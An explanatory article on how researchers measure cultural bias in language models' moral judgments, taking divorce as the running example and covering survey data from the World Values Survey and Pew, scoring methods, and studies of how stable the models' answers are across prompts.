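# Where cultural bias in language models' answers about divorce and other moral questions comes from

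## The divorce question, the surveys and how a model's answer is measured

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text to continue or answer new text. A model is culturally biased if its answers tend to resemble the views of some societies more than those of others. Divorce is a convenient test case because pollsters have asked about it in dozens of countries and the answers differ widely. Researchers compare the model's answers with those people gave. Some of the difference can come from the survey or the scoring method, so both should be examined before the model.

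### Two survey questions

The World Values Survey is an academic project that repeats a common questionnaire around the world every few years. Its interviewers read out a list of actions, among them divorce, tax cheating and suicide. According to the EMERGE collection of survey measures, they ask whether each action "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". Respondents pick a number on the justifiability scale, which runs from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

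In Germany the World Values Survey (2023) recorded answers from 1,528 people in 2017 and 2018. Of these, 611 chose 10, 298 chose 5 and 88 chose 1. The unweighted average of those who answered is 7.4, but only 96 people chose 7. King's College London groups the answers instead of averaging them, counting 1 to 3 as not justifiable, 4 to 7 as maybe and 8 to 10 as justifiable. On that grouping, 57 percent of the Germans who answered find divorce justifiable and 10 percent find it not justifiable.

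In the same wave of the survey, the regional averages were 3.8 in Africa, 3.9 in Asia, 5.2 in Latin America, 6.5 in Europe and North America and 7.35 in Oceania, according to *Aceptación del divorcio en el mundo* (Rojas López, 2026), a study in a United Nations population journal. The study also found that support for gender equality accounts for 64 percent of the variation in acceptance, while a country's divorce rate accounts for about 0.5 percent, so the divorce rate is a poor guide to whether people approve of divorce.

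In 2013, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, instead asked people whether they personally believed that getting a divorce was "morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or is it not a moral issue". Interviewers also noted when a respondent volunteered that it depends on the situation. The table compares figures from Pew's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014) with those from its *Topline questionnaire* (2026), which reports a repeat of the question in 2025.

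| Country | 2013: acceptable | 2013: unacceptable | 2013: not a moral issue | 2025: acceptable | 2025: unacceptable | 2025: not a moral issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 58% | 7% | 32% | 59% | 5% | 33% |
| United States | 33% | 22% | 36% | 31% | 23% | 45% |
| Turkey | 32% | 27% | 24% | 29% | 17% | 45% |
| India | 18% | 53% | 10% | 12% | 65% | 13% |
| Kenya | 17% | 59% | 13% | 46% | 30% | 22% |
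| Nigeria | 12% | 61% | 12% | 14% | 55% | 17% |

India's earlier figures date from the winter of 2013–14. The two American columns are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 American questionnaire used "morally wrong" where the others used "morally unacceptable", and Pew had by then moved its American interviews from the telephone to the web.

The countries on the wider 2013 list are hard to group. The share of respondents who called divorce unacceptable was highest in Ghana (80 percent), Uganda (76) and Pakistan (73). It was 7 percent in Egypt, the same as in Germany, and 6 percent in Jordan.

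Opinions about divorce also change over time. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports that disapproval of divorce fell in half of the 22 countries that Pew surveyed both in 2013 and for the new report. It fell most in Kenya and rose in India. Much of the research on language models still uses the 2013 figures, so a model that accurately described Kenyans' current views would lose points in those studies.

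### What the papers get wrong about the Pew data

*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023), an early and widely used study, states that 100 people from each country took part in the Pew survey and that the questions were in English. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure of about 100 people per country.

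Pew's documentation contradicts both statements. Pew Research Center's *Survey Methods* (2014) lists 24 of the countries, with samples ranging from 792 adults in El Salvador to 1,201 in Pakistan. Interviewers worked face to face in local languages, such as Kiswahili and English in Kenya, and Urdu, Pashto, Punjabi, Saraiki and Sindhi in Pakistan. The mistake about numbers may come from Pew's results tables, where a column headed "Total" gives the percentage 100 in every row.

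The country percentages are the same either way, so scores that researchers calculated from them stand. But the sample size affects how far the percentages can be trusted. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, whereas Pew gives margins between 3.5 and 5.3 points for every country on the list except Turkey (7.7). The language matters too, because most of the human answers were not in English, and part of the dispute about models concerns what happens when the question is not in English.

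Countries with different views can also get the same score when researchers turn Pew's three answers into one number. Researchers usually count "acceptable" as +1, "not a moral issue" as 0 and "unacceptable" as −1, and take the average. In France in 2013, 43 percent of people called divorce acceptable and 5 percent called it unacceptable, which gives 0.38. In Brazil, the figures were 62 and 24 percent, which also gives 0.38. Brazilians were nearly five times as likely as the French to call divorce unacceptable, but the scores match because half the French said it was not a moral issue.

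Mohammadi and colleagues set missing answers to zero on the World Values Survey's 1-to-10 scale before averaging. If those zeros stayed in the average, they pulled every country's average toward "never justifiable", most of all in countries where many people declined to answer. Germany's average would fall only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.3.

### From raw text to assistant

Developers build a model in stages, and a bias could enter at any of them.

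In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect text, largely from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody instructs the model about divorce at this stage, but the words that tend to follow "getting a divorce is" in the training text affect the probabilities it learns. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a survey question with an answer or with the next question in the survey.

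Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with example answers: people write or select good replies to a range of requests, and the model learns to predict those replies as it learned to predict web pages. In preference training, which comes next, the model produces several replies to one request, and human raters, or another model following written guidelines, choose the best one. Developers then adjust the model to make replies like the preferred one more likely. Many do this through a reward model, a second model trained to score replies as the raters would. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a piece of code, the reward can come directly from checking the result.

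The people who write the examples and guidelines and give the ratings all have some influence on a model's answers about divorce, even if they never mention the subject. A general preference for tactful, non-judgmental replies could be enough to affect those answers.

### Three ways to get a number out of a model

The simplest method is to ask the question many times and tally the answers. Repeated runs can differ because models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less probable words. Ramezani and Xu asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a multiple-choice question with three degrees of acceptability. They asked it five times for each topic and country and averaged the results.

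The average of a model's repeated answers may be informative. Their spread is harder to interpret, because differences between runs of one program are not differences between people. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, give this as a reason to avoid the method. A model that answered 7 about Germany every time would be close to the German average but would miss the large group of Germans who answered 10 and the smaller group who answered 5.

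Daryani and colleagues instead asked each model to state a probability for every point on the scale. They repeated each request ten times, averaged the stated distributions, and calculated the mean to compare with the survey's. They cite Meister and colleagues (2025), who found that this method recovers the distribution of human opinion better than repeated sampling or token probabilities do. The method suits questions about a population. Even when Daryani and colleagues named no country, they asked about "a population of adults", so those figures show how a model describes people in general. The model may answer differently when a user simply asks whether divorce is wrong.

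The remaining method needs no answer from the model at all. The researcher takes two sentences that differ only in their judgment, such as "In Kenya getting a divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never justifiable", and looks up how probable the model makes each ending. The score is

score = log [ P("always justifiable") / P("never justifiable") ]

where P is the probability of the phrase given the words before it. A positive score means that the favourable ending is the more probable one, a negative score the reverse, and zero a tie. Since any one phrase may be common or rare for reasons unrelated to morality, Ramezani and Xu average the score over five pairs. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, with natural logarithms.

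| Word pair | Invented P, favourable | Invented P, unfavourable | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| always / never justifiable | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | −0.69 |
| morally good / morally bad | 0.0060 | 0.0030 | 0.69 |
| right / wrong | 0.0120 | 0.0080 | 0.41 |
| ethically right / ethically wrong | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 0.22 |
| ethical / unethical | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0.41 |

The five logarithms add up to about 1.03, so their average is 0.21, which means the favourable wording is, on average, about 1.2 times as probable as the unfavourable one. Using the first pair alone would have given the same model a score unfavourable to divorce.

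Ramezani and Xu's published formula uses only the probability of the last token in each sentence. This works for "right" and "wrong", because those words carry the moral judgment. But "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" end in the same word, so the formula compares how likely "justifiable" is after "always" with how likely it is after "never". It ignores the probabilities of "always" and "never" themselves, which carry the judgment in these sentences. Mohammadi and colleagues say they use the log-probability of the whole statement, which avoids this problem.

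A score of 0.21 also doesn't correspond to a fixed point on the justifiability scale. Mohammadi and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest across all topics and countries becomes −1 and the highest +1, which makes each score depend on the others in the batch. They then correlate the scores with the survey's to measure whether the two sets rise and fall together. A model that placed every country two points too high would still get a perfect correlation, although a uniform lean like that is one of the things people mean by bias.

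Researchers cannot always choose how to measure a model's answer. Base models are often bad at answering questions, so researchers tend to compare the probabilities that the models assign to sentences. Mohammadi and colleagues could not get those probabilities for GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, through the interface they used, so they asked it for a rating from −1 to +1 and analysed models scored by rating separately from those scored by probability. A difference between a base model's log-probability score and an assistant's stated rating cannot be credited to post-training alone, because the method of measurement differs too.

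### Countries, cultures and WEIRD societies

Nearly all of this research treats a country as if it were a culture, because the surveys draw national samples and a country's name fits easily into a question. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge that a country does not fully represent the cultures within it.

National averages can hide large differences between groups. In Pew's 2025 figures, 29 percent of Christians in the United States call divorce morally wrong, compared with 11 percent of people with no religion and 3 percent of Jews. In Nigeria, 63 percent of Muslims and 51 percent of Christians call it wrong. Pew Research Center's *What's morally acceptable?* found a partisan gap on divorce among Americans in the earlier survey. Views of divorce also vary with personal values. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (Mentser and Sagiv, 2025) drew on more than 100,000 people in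 over 55 countries and found that those who prize self-direction, stimulation and pleasure consider divorce more justifiable.

Rojas López reports that men and women differ little in their acceptance of divorce in most countries, though women are clearly more accepting than men in Iran and Jordan, and less accepting in Pakistan. Evans and colleagues report that the hardening of attitudes toward divorce in India since 2013 came largely from women. The effect of age is less settled. Rojas López cites a study from the 1980s in which older Americans were more accepting and a recent European study in which younger people were.

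Still, the country is a better stand-in than these splits might suggest, and it can predict someone's view of divorce better than their religion does. Among Muslims, the share who call divorce unacceptable is 17 percent in Turkey, 44 percent in Indonesia and 74 percent in India. Indian Hindus, at 64 percent, are far closer to Indian Muslims than Turkish Muslims are.

Many papers group countries even more coarsely, under the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), which describes the societies that psychologists have studied most. Daryani and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' answers track WEIRD populations most closely. Divorce alone is a weak test of that claim. In 2025, 23 percent of Americans called it morally wrong, while 17 percent of people in Turkey, 12 percent in Argentina and South Korea, and 7 percent in Japan found it unacceptable. If a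 model answers that there is nothing wrong with divorce, its answer is closer to public opinion in Japan than in the United States.

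## A model's own verdict and its report of what others think

If a user asks whether divorce is wrong without naming a population, and the model answers that there is nothing wrong with it, the answer is a verdict. If the user asks what Japanese people think of divorce, the answer is a report, and if the user tells the model to reply as a person from Japan would, it is a role answer. Researchers can compare a verdict with opinion in Japan or the United States, even though it is not about either country. Papers on cultural bias often don't keep these kinds of answer separate, though a finding about reports may not hold for verdicts.

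### Three questions about divorce

Take Kenya, where Pew found opinion divided in 2025. A user could ask a model any of these questions:

- "Is it morally acceptable to get a divorce?" (verdict)
- "What do people in Kenya think about getting a divorce?" (report)
- "Answer as a person from Kenya would: is it morally acceptable to get a divorce?" (role answer)

A model's report of what others think is easier to check than its own verdict, because the report is a factual claim. According to Pew's figures, "Most Kenyans think divorce is wrong" was true in 2013 and false in 2025. A model could get this wrong in 2025 just because much of its training text is old.

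A model that calls divorce acceptable agrees with 46 percent of Kenyans and disagrees with 65 percent of Indians. Surveys can show whose opinions the model's verdict most resembles, but not whether it is correct.

A single answer given in the role of a Kenyan can hardly be wrong either, since many real Kenyans would give each of the possible replies. Mistakes show up only across many answers. If a researcher asks a hundred times and gets "acceptable" every time, each reply is believable, but the set leaves out the 30 percent of Kenyans who call divorce unacceptable. A model could state Pew's percentages perfectly and still give the same answer every time it plays a Kenyan.

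A verdict and a report can also differ without contradiction. Someone who sees no harm in divorce can tell a friend that most Indians disapprove of it, and a model can do the same. But a researcher's wording can leave unclear which of the two they want. "In Kenya getting a divorce is never justifiable" could describe what Kenyans believe, or it could be the moral view of a writer, perhaps an American, about divorces that take place in Kenya. The probability that a model assigns to the sentence doesn't show which reading it reflects.

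### What "acceptable" can mean

The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an act is legal, that it is morally permitted, or that people put up with it in those around them. Acts are often acceptable in one sense but not another, and the Philippines is a useful case because its divorce law is so unusual.

Philippine law has no general provision for absolute divorce, which ends a marriage and lets both spouses remarry. Divina (2026), in *No need to prove the obvious*, quotes a Supreme Court justice's observation that only the Philippines and the Vatican still lack it. But if a Filipino's foreign spouse obtains a divorce abroad and can remarry, the Filipino may remarry too once a Philippine court has recognised the divorce. On 7 October 2026 the Supreme Court approved rules under which the Filipino spouse must still prove the divorce but no longer has to prove the foreign law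 that allowed it.

Filipino politicians disagree about whether to change the law. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a divorce bill in May 2024, but the Senate's version stalled in committee, according to the Daily Tribune (2025). *Evolution of Divorce Bills* (2024) describes the bills then pending as the closest the country had come to a divorce law since it abolished divorce in 1950. The next Congress had to start again, and in June 2026 campaigners were still going through a working draft line by line, according to the UP Gender Law and Policy Program's *UP GLPP continues its legislative work toward the passage of the law* (2026). Later that month Couples for Christ, a Christian group opposed to the change, read out its objections in the House and published them as *Support and Promote Marriage. Do not just End it* (2026).

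Suppose a model answers "no" when a user asks whether divorce is acceptable in the Philippines. The answer is nearly right as a statement of the law. As a verdict, it is open to dispute, and the Philippine Congress is debating the question. It needs support from a poll if it is a report of public opinion, because a close vote in the House is weak evidence of what most Filipinos think. A researcher who scores the answer against a survey treats it as a report, whatever "acceptable" meant in the user's question or the model's training text.

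The law is a poor guide to public opinion about divorce in India and Nigeria. Divorce is legal in both countries if the Philippines and the Vatican are the only places without absolute divorce, yet most Indians and Nigerians told Pew in 2025 that it was morally unacceptable.

Neither Pew's question nor the World Values Survey's measures social tolerance of divorce, which is different from moral judgment of it. A man who tells Pew that divorce is unacceptable may still welcome his divorced sister to dinner, and another who says it is not a moral issue may object to a divorced son-in-law. To measure tolerance, a pollster would have to ask how people treat divorced neighbours and relatives. A model that accurately described the stigma of divorce in some country could therefore lose points when scored against either survey's data on moral judgments.

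### Ramezani and Xu's comparison

Ramezani and Xu were the first to compare verdicts and reports about divorce. Earlier researchers had treated morality as if it were the same everywhere, and had found that English-language models rated acts much as English speakers did. Ramezani and Xu scored each topic twice, once without naming a country and once with a country named. The score for "Getting a divorce is wrong" is close to a verdict, while the score for "In Kenya getting a divorce is wrong" is closer to a report, with the ambiguity described above.

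The tests covered three sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the largest with 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They also covered GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Sentence-BERT, which converts a sentence into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. Sentence-BERT was scored with a method from the earlier research, which finds a direction in those numbers that separates right acts from wrong ones and measures how far along it a sentence lies. GPT-3 was scored with both the probability test and a multiple-choice question, so there were six sets of scores. The models' training text was overwhelmingly English, with only about 7 percent of GPT-3's in other languages.

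The human answers came from the World Values Survey (55 countries, 19 topics) and from Pew (40 countries, eight topics). A third set came from 234 English speakers recruited online, about half of them in North America and Europe. The table gives the correlations for three of the six sets of scores. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relation.

| Human answers | Country in the prompt? | GPT-2 Large | GPT-3, probabilities | GPT-3, multiple choice |
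|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | No | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| World Values Survey | No | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| World Values Survey | Yes | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Pew | No | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Pew | Yes | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Ramezani and Xu conclude that the models captured English speakers' norms much better than those of other countries. But the drop in correlation from about 0.8 to about 0.4 probably overstates the difference. As they point out, the English speakers rated many acts on which people everywhere agree, such as killing, while the surveys concentrate on contentious ones such as divorce. Even a model that makes only crude moral distinctions will correlate highly with ratings of a list that includes many uncontroversial acts.

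The survey correlations also mix knowledge of how topics differ with knowledge of how countries differ, because each is calculated over every pair of a topic and a country (1,028 pairs for the World Values Survey). A model that rated stealing low and divorce higher in every country would get a respectable correlation without knowing how countries differ. The table suggests that something like this happened. Naming the country raised GPT-3's correlation with the World Values Survey only from 0.35 to 0.41 on probabilities, and from 0.33 to 0.35 on multiple choice. GPT-2 Large did slightly worse when the country was named. Naming the country helped much more on Pew's questions, so GPT-3 did know something about national differences, but 0.41 is a poor measure of how much it knew.

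Both versions of the multiple-choice question called for a report of what people believe. One began "Do people in [Country] believe that", and the other only left out the country. For the probability test, Ramezani and Xu also tried an unambiguous wording, "People in [Country] believe [Topic] is", followed by the judgment. With this wording, GPT-3's correlation with the World Values Survey fell from 0.41 to 0.08, though its correlation with Pew rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54. GPT-2 Large did worse on both surveys. Because the clearer wording mostly gave worse results, there is reason to doubt that these probabilities directly measure what a model has learned about Kenyans or Germans.

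Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, so the site was evidently in its training text. GPT-3 could therefore have done well on Pew's questions by memorising the results, but the scores it gave the countries, and the resulting ranking, did not match the published figures.

They also tested whether the models captured how much countries disagree about each topic. The spread of the medium-sized GPT-2's scores matched the spread in the World Values Survey well, with a correlation of 0.73. GPT-3 was the best model at rating particular topics in particular countries, but the spread of its scores had no significant relation to the survey's, and its scores implied that stealing was more controversial than abortion.

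### Divorce in rich Western countries

Ramezani and Xu found that all six sets of scores understated how acceptable people in rich Western countries find divorce and sex before marriage, compared with the World Values Survey. People who worry that models are too Western might expect them to exaggerate Western acceptance of divorce instead. For the other countries, many errors overstated acceptance. GPT-3's probabilities made political violence and wife-beating look more acceptable there than respondents had said they were.

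These comparisons use standardised scores, or z-scores, calculated as

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Standardising is a sensible way to compare a log-probability with a survey rating, since they have no common unit, but it changes what "less acceptable" means. Germany's average rating for divorce, 7.4 on the justifiability scale, becomes 0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the survey's average over all topics and countries is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.4. Divorce in Germany then has a z-score of (0.42 + 0.5) / 0.4 = 2.3. Now suppose a model rates nearly everything favourably, with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and gives divorce in Germany 0.6. Its z-score is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 1.5. The model rated divorce as more acceptable than Germans did,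 0.6 against 0.42, but its lower z-score makes it look too harsh.

The finding is therefore that divorce in rich Western countries ranked lower among the models' scores than among respondents' scores. The lower ranking is an error, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 disapproved of divorce or would have told a German user that divorce was wrong.

The results differ when scores are not standardised. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores for divorce over all the countries in the World Values Survey. The survey's average was −0.15, while GPT-2 Medium's was 0.22 and GPT-2 Large's was 0.12. Four of their five models scored higher than the survey average. But the models' scores are differences between log-probabilities, while the survey's are people's ratings, so the size of the gap means little and even its direction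 is uncertain. The two studies do not settle whether GPT-2 was too harsh on divorce or too lenient.

### Training a model on the surveys

Ramezani and Xu then tried to improve the reports by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on a small, specialised set of text). They turned individual survey answers into sentences of the form "A person in [Country] believes [Topic] is [Moral rating]", with up to 100 sentences for each pair of topic and country. For the World Values Survey, they produced about 82,000 sentences, and training and testing took roughly two hours on one graphics processor.

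They held back a fifth of the data to test whether the model had learned anything general. They ran three versions of this test, holding back random topic-country pairs in the first, whole countries in the second, and whole topics in the third. The table shows the correlations on the held-back data.

| Held back from training | World Values Survey: before | World Values Survey: after | Pew: before | Pew: after |
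|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | −0.15 | 0.73 |

These are large gains for a small model. The result for unseen countries is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-2 had already trained on every topic and could do well in a new country by giving divorce, theft and other topics the ratings they usually get elsewhere. Unseen topics were harder, at least on the World Values Survey, where the correlation reached only 0.51. The fine-tuned model was still more accurate for Western countries than for others.

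The fine-tuning that produced these gains also lowered GPT-2's correlation with the English speakers' ratings. The correlation was 0.80 before fine-tuning, 0.70 to 0.72 after training on the World Values Survey, and 0.61 to 0.67 after training on Pew. Ramezani and Xu call this a trade-off between knowledge of many cultures and knowledge of English speakers' norms.

All the training sentences described what somebody in a named country believed, but the English speakers' test names no country, so training on reports of others' beliefs had changed something close to the model's own verdicts. A developer who wants a model to describe Kenyan opinion more accurately therefore can't assume that the model's own judgments will stay the same. But the fall may have had little to do with culture. GPT-2 had just been trained on tens of thousands of nearly identical sentences about a handful of topics,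 and that alone could make it worse at rating unrelated acts. Fine-tuning it on equally repetitive text about something other than morality would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Larger and instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are long out of date, so their correlations are of historical interest. In 2025 a group at Utrecht University repeated and extended the test on later models, many of them instruction-tuned (trained on example answers).

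In their first follow-up, Mohammadi and colleagues scored about twenty models against the same two surveys. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, correlated at 0.54 with the World Values Survey and 0.57 with Pew. GPT-4o correlated at 0.50 and 0.62. Gemma, a Google model with only 9 billion parameters, was close behind at 0.44 and 0.57. Some much larger models did badly. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from Meta, scored about zero on both surveys, and its predecessor Llama 2 scored −0.33 and −0.60. So neither size nor instruction tuning guaranteed a good result. A model that had learned nothing about moral opinion should score near zero, so a score as low as −0.60 suggests a problem with the wording or the scoring.

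The OpenAI models had an advantage because only they gave direct ratings. The rating prompt also asked how justifiable the behaviour was, so a model could again give its own verdict when the researchers wanted it to report what others think.

Mohammadi and colleagues list divorce among the easier topics. The models' average error on divorce, measured against the World Values Survey, was 0.39, compared with 0.95 on political violence. An error of 0.39 is about 1.8 points on the justifiability scale, which is more than the difference between the average answers in Africa (3.8) and Latin America (5.2). A model with a typical error on divorce could therefore give an African country a score typical of Latin America.

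*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* returned to small models, such as GPT-2 and a 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, to test whether they understate the differences between countries. For divorce, the variance between countries, a measure of spread, was about 0.125 in the World Values Survey and between 0.004 and 0.024 in the models. The lack of a common unit makes variances hard to compare, as it does averages, so this gap may not mean that the models understate the differences. A more reliable test is whether the topics that divide countries most in the survey also divide them most in the model, because a change of unit doesn't affect the result. None of the models showed a significant relation, though with only 19 topics in one survey and eight in the other, the test could have detected only a strong one.

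The best results came from a change of prompt. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) told twenty models to act as a moral philosopher analysing cultural values. Each model had to recall the named country's main social norms on the topic, reason about whether that culture accepted the behaviour, and then give a score. The researchers averaged five runs. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, reached a correlation of 0.90 with the World Values Survey, and GPT-4o reached 0.89, up from 0.50 in the earlier study. The weakest model, OpenAI's o1-mini, reached 0.67.

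*EvalMORAAL* describes these figures as moral alignment, but the prompt has the model report what others think and gives it steps for doing so. A model could score 0.90 and still give every user the same verdict of its own on divorce. The figures show that GPT-4o could produce far better reports than it did in the earlier test, so a low correlation may reflect a poor question more than a lack of knowledge.

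The two papers also report very different results for Llama 3.3, though both scored it by sentence probabilities. Its correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.04 in the first follow-up by Mohammadi and colleagues and 0.66 in *EvalMORAAL*. The second study replaced two of the five word pairs and averaged the probabilities over tokens, but these changes look too small to account for so large a difference. Until someone explains it, a single correlation of this kind is weak evidence about any particular model.

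Divorce was again one of the easier topics in *EvalMORAAL*. The average error was 0.22 for the strongest group of models and 0.33 for the weakest, or roughly 1 and 1.5 points on the justifiability scale. But divorce was also among the topics on which models most often split into permissive and restrictive camps, typically on questions about countries where religion has a strong influence.

Averaged over all topics, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, with the weakest results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. We can't tell from these averages whether the reports about divorce were also worse there, because the models made their largest errors on violence. All the prompts were in English, and the gap might have been smaller or larger if researchers had asked about each country in a language its people speak.

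## Whether there is a stable answer to explain

Llama 3.3 scored very differently against the same survey in two papers by Mohammadi and colleagues. Looking for the cause of such a result in the training text is premature until we know whether the model or the test produced it.

A test is reliable if the same question gets the same answer. Repeated trials, such as those the journalist Kelsey Piper ran when comparing languages, check this for one exact wording. The answer should also stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options. A test is valid if its result predicts what the researcher cares about. For divorce, that is usually the advice a model gives users who ask for it, since few people ask a chatbot to rate divorce from 1 to 10.

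A model can give the same answer every time it is asked a question directly, yet that answer may not predict the advice it gives in conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between the winner and a malaria charity. It gave the charity all £97 all 20 times. When the same model advised real participants in live chats, it suggested an amount in 64 percent of them. The average was about £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model was accommodating the user's point of view.

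### Forced choices and free text

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts that pushed the model to pick an option.

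When the prompt did not press them to choose, the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested often did not pick an option. The most compliant, a version of Mistral, chose one 76 percent of the time, and three of the four GPT models never did. Of 100 sampled unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model could not hold opinions and 63 argued both sides. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt made some models comply more often, but it made Llama 2 comply less often and hardly affected GPT-4.

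The researchers then presented each proposition to two compliant models in ten nearly identical ways. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". People are sensitive to wording too, but *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that all nine models it tested changed their answers significantly in response to changes that do not affect people's answers.

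The models also answered differently in free text. When the prompt asked for a blog post or an opinion piece with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition. Random instability would have produced switches both ways, so the format probably caused the change, either because the list of options encouraged agreement or because the writing task encouraged disagreement. A model with a habit of agreeing could endorse both "divorce is acceptable" and "divorce is wrong".

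Both models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side of the chart under all ten wordings, although their exact positions moved a long way. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar finding by Rozado, that the direction of models' political lean is consistent across different tests. The direction of a lean can therefore be more reliable than its size.

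Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, also compared short answers with long ones, using five families of small open models. The models chose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, then wrote lists of arguments, putting the values they preferred first. The value rankings from the two tasks were only weakly related. The order of arguments only indirectly measures what a model would recommend, so this is weaker evidence than the direct reversals Röttger and colleagues found.

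### Option order, wording and scale

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They listed the options in ascending and then descending order, and asked for either the number of an option or its full text. Changing the format in these ways often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries on the same questions, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

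The format effect of 0.114 is about one point on the justifiability scale. Countries differ more than that about divorce. Mohammadi and colleagues reported a variance of 0.125 on a scale from −1 to +1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.6 points on the justifiability scale. A one-point effect could obscure the difference between Latin America (5.2) and Europe and North America (6.5), but it is too small to make an African average (3.8) look like Oceania's (7.35).

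Leaving out an option can matter even more. An earlier study had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a "no preference" option, and GPT-4o chose it every time. When they removed the option, a ranking of nationalities reappeared. Pew's divorce question has a similar option, "not a moral issue." A researcher who leaves it out forces the model to take a side, which many respondents declined to do.

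Khan and colleagues tested the effect of the number of points on the scale with a different task, in which models rated job applicants' cover letters that expressed contrasting cultural values. Switching between four, five and six points changed the ratings little, but asking for reasons before the rating sometimes changed them a lot. They also grouped 65 countries by six dimensions of cultural values and found that groupings based on one or two dimensions barely predicted the grouping based on all six. That was true of surveyed people as well as models, so a model that resembles Germans on divorce may not resemble them on much else.

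More recent work also finds that models' answers change with the prompt, but its figures may overstate how much. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of open models and measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced the most common answer. On opinion questions, including World Values Survey items, consistency was 0.888 when they paraphrased the instruction but only 0.328 when they reordered the options. Reordering the options also gave a consistency of just 0.485 on factual questions, which is odd because a model that knows the answer to a science question should choose it wherever it appears. If the calculation compared the options' letters rather than their content, a model that always chose the same answer would be scored as inconsistent.

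Paraphrasing a question is riskier when it changes the word that expresses the judgment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Measuring the Machine* that Google's LaMDA model gave divergent answers in 2022 to questions about whether family was "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Swapping "justifiable" for "unjustifiable" could cause the same problem in questions about divorce.

The way a researcher collects answers can also change which population a model appears to resemble. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models and measured the average squared difference between each model's answers and a country's mean answers, where zero is a perfect match. Mistral, reasoning before each answer, scored 0.022 against the United States when Libovický averaged many sampled runs, which is about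 the difference between some Western countries. In a single run that always took the most probable next word, it scored 0.188, much more than the difference of 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

### Evidence that some answers are stable

Daryani and colleagues asked models for whole distributions of answers, partly because they considered this method insensitive to wording. They cite correlations above 0.96 from Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. Liu and colleagues scored how closely each model's stated distributions on 144 questions matched those of 66 countries. They then shuffled the options or altered the examples in the prompt, and correlated the countries' new scores with the old ones. They did not reword the questions or measure whether individual answers stayed the same, so the correlations don't show that the method is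 insensitive to wording.

The result supports claims about overall resemblance. If a model's answers were closer to Americans' than to Egyptians' before the shuffle, they almost certainly still were afterwards. But shifts on individual questions can cancel out across 144 questions, so the answer about divorce could change a good deal without affecting the scores much.

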